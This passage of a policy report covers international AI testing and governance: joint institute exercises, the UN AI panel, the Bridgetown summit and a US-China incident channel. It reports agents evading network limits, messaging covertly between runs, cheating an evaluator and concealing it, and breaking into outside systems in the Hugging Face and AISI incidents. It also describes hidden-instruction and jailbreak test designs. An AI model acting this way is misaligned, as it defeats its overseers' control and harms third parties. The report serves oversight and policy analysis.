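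A company can also keep a model out of Europe, though few developers would probably want to give up a market of about 450 million people. A company that sells even one high-risk model there must explain its safety practices, many of which it probably applies to all its models. But from this the Office learns about the company rather than the model it has withheld. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

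## Joint testing by the international network of AI institutes

The EU's AI Office also tests models together with other governments, through a network that ten members founded in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its AI institute or a similar government office. The plan dates from a Seoul summit six months earlier. Italy and Germany signed the statement behind it and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but neither was among the founders.

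The network cannot require its members or AI companies to do anything. Its founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), describes a "forum" whose members "plan" to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Members may share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate", so each government can withhold its results. In a joint test, each institute uses whatever access to models it already has. The AI Office can demand access to a model under EU law, but membership gives the other nine no right to see that model.

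China is not a member of the network. Some Chinese experts joined meetings in San Francisco, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Shortly before the meetings, *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) argued that Beijing should help set global norms because of its role in developing the technology. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as its self-declared counterpart to the institutes. If the association published its own test results, network members would have no joint work with it to help them interpret the scores.

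### The change of name

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members confirmed the change in San Diego, where the UK became coordinator. The United States had been the first chair, according to a 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The coordinator organises the work and leads the drafting of guidance, but has no authority over the other members. Hersey and Yoo (2025), who saw a draft document, reported that the new name dropped "safety" to reflect a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

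The UK and US governments explain the change differently. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents it as a way to keep the science of testing up with the technology, and argues that tests build the public trust people need before they will adopt AI. The US account is more openly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests in the network.

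The new name also fits a pattern of dropping the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute removed the word from its name a few months later. In 2026 a consortium run by NIST did the same, and The National (2026) reports that the agency linked the change to President Trump's AI action plan. The network's new name may have helped to keep the United States involved. The participant lists for both joint exercises of 2025 include no American representatives, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting.

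The joint exercises had always been mainly about method, even under the old name, so critics who read the name change as a retreat from safety would have mixed evidence for it.

### The first two exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test in which some questions cannot be answered from the passage. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

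| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three institutes' mathematics scores initially differed by more than six points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They could not explain the difference from the scores alone, so they exchanged code and records and found two causes: how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how long they let the model reason.

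The gap in reading came from differences in prompting, not a bug. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. All three results are valid, but they measure the model's performance with different amounts of help.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had urged the network to choose work that the institutes could do better together than separately, and testing in several languages is a good example. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing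 of foundation AI models* (2025), and institutes from six other members joined them.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, though on privacy both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

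A third AI model also graded the answers, and disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu. It often misgraded answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Translation also caused problems. One prompt about violating copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense to the Canadian annotators because the copyright had expired in Canada.

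### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives its size as about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The full report, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, counts 156 per language, which makes 1,404. The agents worked with simulated tools that could not affect anything real, and they faced three kinds of task:

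- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does not carry out the instruction. It fails if it refuses the harmless request.
- A user makes a harmless request that is vague or risky, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask what to do.

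Model A, a larger closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average and did best in English, at about 57%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23% and did best in French, at about 35%. Some pass rates in the earlier chatbot exercise were as high as 99%, though the models and tasks were different. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so Model A's 57% has a margin of error of roughly eight points.

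An agent could fail a test without being unsafe, because the scoring also failed agents that were not capable enough to finish a harmless task. Even in English, this happened in about 30% of such cases. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Model B's pass rate on the data-leak tasks was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that reviewed the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in that language. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

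Two other models, C and D, judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators labelled the same runs. On average, Model C disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and both judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed the agent for starting, but some of the judges passed it because it had not finished.

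Disagreement on this scale could greatly change an agent's measured pass rate. If humans pass an agent on 46% of tasks and an AI judge disagrees with them on 23%, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 23% to 69%, depending on which way it errs. The judges were too lenient in most languages, but both judges were stricter than the humans in Mandarin, so a tester could not apply the same correction to every language. The humans also disagreed with each other at times, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

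### The cyber strand

Britain's AISI led the other strand, on hacking. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The other two were Britain and Australia. They tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode. They changed one setting at a time to see how much it affected the results.

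| Setting | What the institutes tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | 0.55 to 1.15 | One model did worse at high settings, the other barely changed |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no extra successes at the higher limit |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty stopped falling much after 5 |
| Instructions | Two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
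| Tools | Removal of one of the two main tools | No significant effect, but far more tokens used |

Doubling the token limit hardly helped Model E, even though it had hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, because it was mostly repeating plans that had already failed. Model F tended to give up early instead. This result may not hold for stronger models, which can make better use of extra tokens. A limit that made little difference in 2025 could cause testers to miss much of what a newer model can do.

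The joint report contains an error about which model gets worse as the temperature rises. The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues identifies Model E, but their list of key findings and AISI's summary identify Model F. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right because it gives the scores and a plausible cause: Model F had additional settings that ruled out unlikely words, so the same temperature affected the two models differently.

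The test software also had faults. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, both models failed all ten times after the test machine could not download a file that a person could open in a browser. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The search did not prove that the faults it found caused the failures, and a better model might have worked around many of them. Still, some of the scores probably understate what the models could do.

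Blocked internet access also interfered with many of the hardest tasks. Opening the connection would remove that problem, but Claude Mythos 5 reached real people through AISI's open connection in July 2026.

### How two institutes can reach different verdicts

A model's test score depends partly on the instructions, tools and time limit it is given, and on the program that scores it. Suppose two governments agree that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Their institutes test the same model on the same tasks, but Institute A's test setup has a tight token limit and some undiscovered bugs.

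| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can solve in good conditions | 60 | 60 |
| Solutions lost to the token limit | 7 | 0 |
| Correct answers that the scoring program misreads | 4 | 0 |
| Tasks blocked by a missing file or connection | 5 | 0 |
| Reported score | 44 | 60 |

Institute A would clear the model, and Institute B would not. Each of A's faults resembles one that turned up in the joint exercises.

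The two institutes can reach different verdicts from identical records. Suppose a weaker model succeeds 10% of the time at every task and gets ten attempts at each. Institute A averages all the attempts and reports 10%. Institute B counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and reports about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). B's measure is better for assessing an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and A's for one who gets a single chance. The choice matters in practice because roughly half of the Intercode tasks in the cyber strand had both successful and failed attempts.

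Governments have good reasons to rely on each other's tests. Developers would face fewer repeated evaluations, and countries without their own cyber ranges could still learn from others' results. Another institute could have stood in for AISI during the two months when it paused its riskiest tests. But if governments accept each other's results before they agree on methods, a developer could take its model to the institute with the weakest test. Low scores are more dangerous to accept on trust than high ones, because bugs, tight limits and poor instructions all make a model look less capable than it is.

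Chemical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety tests if the laboratories follow common test guidelines and quality rules. Governments inspect the laboratories for compliance. The AI network has started to write guidelines, but its mission statement does not provide for inspections.

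### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for evaluators outside government, the kind of firm that the six signatories of the White House accord must hire by the end of the year. It covers tests that a computer grades, often with another AI model as the judge.

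To keep results comparable, scoring should always be the same under the guidance. Instructions and settings may differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. This is sensible, but two institutes can both follow the guidance and still get scores as far apart as the 2024 reading results.

The guidance recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups so that testers don't tune their methods to the questions they will report on. A tester explores with two to five questions, refines the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. On a small benchmark, this prevents tuning to the scored questions but makes the score less precise. Intercode's 79 tasks would leave about 20 for the final score, and a result of 50% on 20 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.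 According to the guidance itself, the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

Much of the other advice responds to problems the institutes had met themselves. The guidance advises evaluators to start with small runs, read transcripts, check AI judges against human ones, and keep full records of the model version, the settings and the code. They should also note which company hosted the model, since a host may run a compressed version that performs worse. The guidance suggests detecting this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. That will catch a badly hosted model, but a tester who looks for errors only when the scores differ will tend to reproduce the developer's mistakes.

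The guidance leaves out agents, safeguard testing and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Only the first of the network's three exercises clearly falls within the guidance's scope. This is the best evidence for the critics' reading of the new name, although the members say they will cover agents next. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, which the founding statement listed as one of the members' common tasks. Two governments could therefore follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

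### What the members have not settled

In February 2026 the members listed the points they agreed on, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report their uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the proposals that three institutes had published on three of these questions by July.

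Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about purpose and method, but should withhold test material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with details of successful jailbreaks. But these are also the fields in which governments most need to check each other's work. The benchmark the United States uses to decide which models count as "covered" is classified, so other members cannot reproduce its results unless Washington shares it.

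Singapore addressed the testing of whole systems. The public uses a model inside a product with its own filters, tools and instructions, so testing the model alone can overstate or understate what the product can do. AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra's attacks, for example, came from a model without its cyber filters. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments, representative data, and measures that record how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. This would make tests more relevant but harder to compare, since two institutes could test the same model in different products and correctly report different results.

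France's institute considered how to test AI systems with little money, time or expertise. It advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds a signal. However, a quick test that finds nothing does not rule out a dangerous ability, which may appear only after careful elicitation. Institutes can also save resources by dividing the work. In the third exercise, Canada's institute handled Farsi and Singapore's handled Hindi, so no institute had to find experts in all nine languages.

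## The United Nations scientific panel and the call for a global framework

The network's joint tests involve ten members, so most countries know only what those ten publish. The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give all 193 member states the same evidence at the same time. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research. They do not test models themselves, and no one is required to give them access to any.

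### Members, mandate and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore report that safeguards are failing, but it cannot tell governments to pass a law in response. It may also write thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. Military AI is outside its remit.

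Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States, which had let the resolution pass six months earlier, demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

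The limit on how many panel members can share a nationality does little to restrict the representation of one country's industry. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members who work mainly for big American technology companies. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists only two US nationals, so at least two of those four are nationals of other countries.

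The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where the panel presents its report to governments, companies and civil society. The Dialogue cannot make rules either. It first met in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. The panel had planned to present its first annual report there, but it had only a preliminary one four months after its members first met. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

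### Why the panel does not work like the IPCC

Governments gave the AI panel a very different procedure from that of the IPCC, the UN climate panel usually cited as its precedent. The table also includes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per assessment | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year |
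| Who sets the procedure | All member governments | The panel itself | Principles published by the UK government |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | None | Nominees advise the chair |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |

An AI panel could not work at the IPCC's pace. If scientists had started a six-year assessment when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, they would still have more than two years to go.

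When governments must approve a scientific text, they can weaken sentences they dislike, but they will find it awkward to dispute the science later. Nobody outside the AI panel approves its findings, which makes them quicker to publish and harder to water down, but also easier for governments to ignore.

Governments argued about their influence over the panel when they negotiated the resolution. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise that would let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes and change the wording by a two-thirds majority. Governments could not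 agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own.

At the February vote, Britain urged the panel to publish those rules. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that they still could not tell how the panel chose its topics or settled disagreements. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say what they gave. These critics do not oppose the panel itself, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

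Critics' best objection is that the preliminary report relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. The panel cannot easily avoid this, because often nobody else has the data, but it could mark which findings depend on developers' unverified claims.

The panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs that report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel's preliminary report, which Le Poidevin covered for Reuters, describes almost the same "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues described in February. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* says that advisers from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and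 the UN assist with the older report, so it isn't a purely Western project either. The UN panel may add little science on frontier risks, but it does cover the benefits of AI and its effects on poorer countries, and it has a guaranteed hearing before every government.

### The Hugging Face brief

The panel's first thematic brief, published on September 21, 2026, is about the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes how the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal the cheating, and broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, all without step-by-step human direction.

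According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that was not designed for communication between agents. Some risked getting no reward in order to help the group, and called this a "sacrifice".

Researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to a loss of control, Bengio said in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found all three in OpenAI's systems:

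- **A misaligned goal.** The agents pursued success in the evaluation even when that meant cheating.
- **The capability to pursue it.** They were skilled enough to gain internet and administrator access that they were not supposed to have.
- **An environment that allowed it.** OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. People did stop these agents, but the panel warns that this does not guarantee they could stop more capable ones, which may understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

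The brief reviews practices from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It makes no recommendations, although the Global Issues headline suggests otherwise. But it comes close to recommending an international reporting system when it notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Individual panel members can be more direct. Qinghua Lu, one of the 40, said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

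For its facts, the panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, the nonprofit that later tested OpenAI's monitoring system. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion from its side, but OpenAI held the records of how it had trained the agents, what they wrote to each other and which controls were missing inside its network. METR gave the panel a second account, though it too needs a company's consent to see such records. The panel had no way to demand the rest, whereas the EU's AI Office sent a formal request when it found OpenAI's voluntary documents insufficient. If OpenAI had kept the incident secret, the panel might never have written its brief.

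Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel misread the case and that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They want the company held liable, and they object to phrases such as "willingly took the risk", which treat a model's text as evidence of a mind. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) makes the same objection to the word "rogue".

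They are right that the language matters, since blaming the agents can excuse the company. But the panel did address OpenAI's part. It called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson and attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Bad security also explains only how the agents got out, not why they concealed their cheating. A lack of legitimate options doesn't explain all misbehaviour either, since some of the agents in AISI's July accident attacked outsiders when they could have solved the task properly.

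The critics have a better case on liability. The panel mentioned it as an option but focused on the difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Courts deal with both questions in other industries.

### The Bridgetown summit

On November 23, 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's Chinese service reported more than 250 attendees, including some from governments, technology companies and AI safety institutes. Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

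allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage all this alone. Three days earlier Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had played down its legal force. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), but something countries can use to build their own safety systems. It is hard to see how both descriptions can be right. An independent evaluator needs access to models, and without a treaty or a regulation the companies could refuse it.

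The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mostly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

Poorer countries need that capacity partly for safety. Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The panel's second brief, published the day before the summit, highlighted the value of testing AI in a country's own languages, where it may be less safe than in English. Such tests can require a lot of hardware. For example, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a government would need 35 of them just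 to load the model. A shared pool would solve that problem for open-weight models, but it would help with closed models only if the developer agreed to provide access.

When asked, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of sale. The switch could work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it could not disable copies of an open-weight model. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little bargaining power on its own.

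### The dispute over a universal body

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. By his count, 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, add that the UN already has results to build on, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. They have a stake in the matter because their organisation proposed an international panel to the UN in 2023.

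An event in June 2026 supports the case for inclusion better than either argument does. Tucker and colleagues recount that an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. Washington already had the kill switch that Mottley wants, and using it cut off everyone's access. Countries that depend on such models have good reason to want a say in when the switch is used.

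Critics of a universal body object to its slow pace. The panel itself is fast enough, since it published its first brief about two months after the incident ended, but governments are much slower. They agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024, then took 11 months to adopt a four-page resolution for a body with no powers, and almost six more to appoint its members. Guterres now wants a framework with independent oversight in about 11 months. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to secure it.

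American opposition is a bigger obstacle. The US delegate told the General Assembly that the UN should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United States has no veto in the Assembly and could not stop the panel, but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind it or its companies. An inspectorate modeled on nuclear inspections would need American and Chinese consent, and a direct channel between the two countries could deal with some incidents without waiting for the other 191 members.

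A coalition of buyers might secure more access to models than a universal body could. Norway and Finland have issued a call for the control of frontier models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by the eve of the summit. In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that developers should have to accept the principles of a similar French appeal before selling in a market. If these governments made incident reports a condition of sale and shared them with the panel, the panel's next brief would depend less on what companies choose to disclose.

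## The United States-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China can warn each other about an AI accident without waiting for the United Nations. At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. This arrangement includes both countries, unlike the White House accord and the network of AI institutes.

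### Two statements about one agreement

The two governments published separate texts within hours of each other. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

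| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Otherwise the passages match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated them together. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses the term. Neither text defines an incident, names an office that would send or receive a warning, or sets a time limit. The Chinese list of eight results has three sentences on AI.

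### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks under Biden. AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University credited that meeting with making discussion of the subject more pragmatic. According to Asia Times (2026), news of a planned official dialogue followed on July 21.

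Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York shortly before the September summit, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry plans to handle the follow-up through the trade talks too. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs or other trade issues could interrupt the AI talks. China has previously broken off talks with Washington over an unrelated dispute. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China ended talks on several subjects, including climate change.

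Bessent raised expectations for November. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met there on November 19, but the accounts of what they agreed differ:

- Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
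- Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication about AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. Xinhua does not mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the channel.

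None of these accounts describes a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working channel, and neither government appears to have announced any of these by early December. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange. If so, it produced a general understanding on military AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

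### Messages without access

An incident channel carries only what one government decides to tell the other. It does not provide verification, which would let each government check what the other has declared. Nobody gains access to a model or a data centre, each government judges the messages it receives, and neither faces a penalty for staying silent. An official who doubts a message can ask another question or look for evidence at home, whereas an IAEA inspector who doubts a declaration can weigh the container of nuclear material.

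A channel is much easier to agree on than an inspectorate because it requires so little. In ordinary times, however, neither government learns from it what the other country's models can do.

### What the Cold War channels needed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link. The link, popularly called the red telephone, was a teletype, which gave translators a written text. The agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators staffed the terminals around the clock and sent test messages every hour.

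President Johnson used the link on June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. American carrier aircraft were heading for the scene, and Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The Soviet side could not inspect the aircraft, but it could watch where they went and compare that with Johnson's explanation.

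The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer had collided with two Soviet ones on consecutive days. The agreement barred crews from actions such as simulating an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It required advance notice, usually three to five days, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, the two navies exchanged information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Senior officers also met every year to review incidents, and kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

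Both arrangements had known contacts and regular practice, and the naval agreement also defined the events it covered. They lasted because neither side wanted an accidental war and both navies had ships to lose, so each side had a reason to answer. Channels between the United States and China have often lacked such a shared reason. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese strategists have argued that crisis lines encourage American patrols near China's coast by making them less risky.

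That objection is weaker for AI, because either country's models could cause an accident in the other. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The model could as easily have got into a Chinese service, or a Chinese model into an American service. But according to EconoTimes, the governments have not published who would staff the AI channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an incident requires it.

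### A hypothetical accident at a port

An American company is training an agent on hacking tasks when a configuration error lets the agent reach the internet. The agent gets into a software supplier's network, and from there into the system that schedules the cranes at a Chinese port. It deletes files to hide its activity, and the cranes stop.

Some of the times below come from real rules and events. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within one hour. The company takes as long to notice and stop its agent as AISI did in July 2026.

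| Hours since the agent reached the internet | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The cranes stop |
| 11 | The port reports the attack to the Chinese authorities |
| 72 | The American company notices unusual traffic |
| 73 | The company stops the run and starts to work out what the agent reached |

Chinese investigators would therefore work on the case for about two and a half days before anyone in the United States knew there was something to report. They would see skilled intruders using American servers to attack a strategic target without demanding a ransom, and might well conclude that an American intelligence agency was responsible. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for an alert, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

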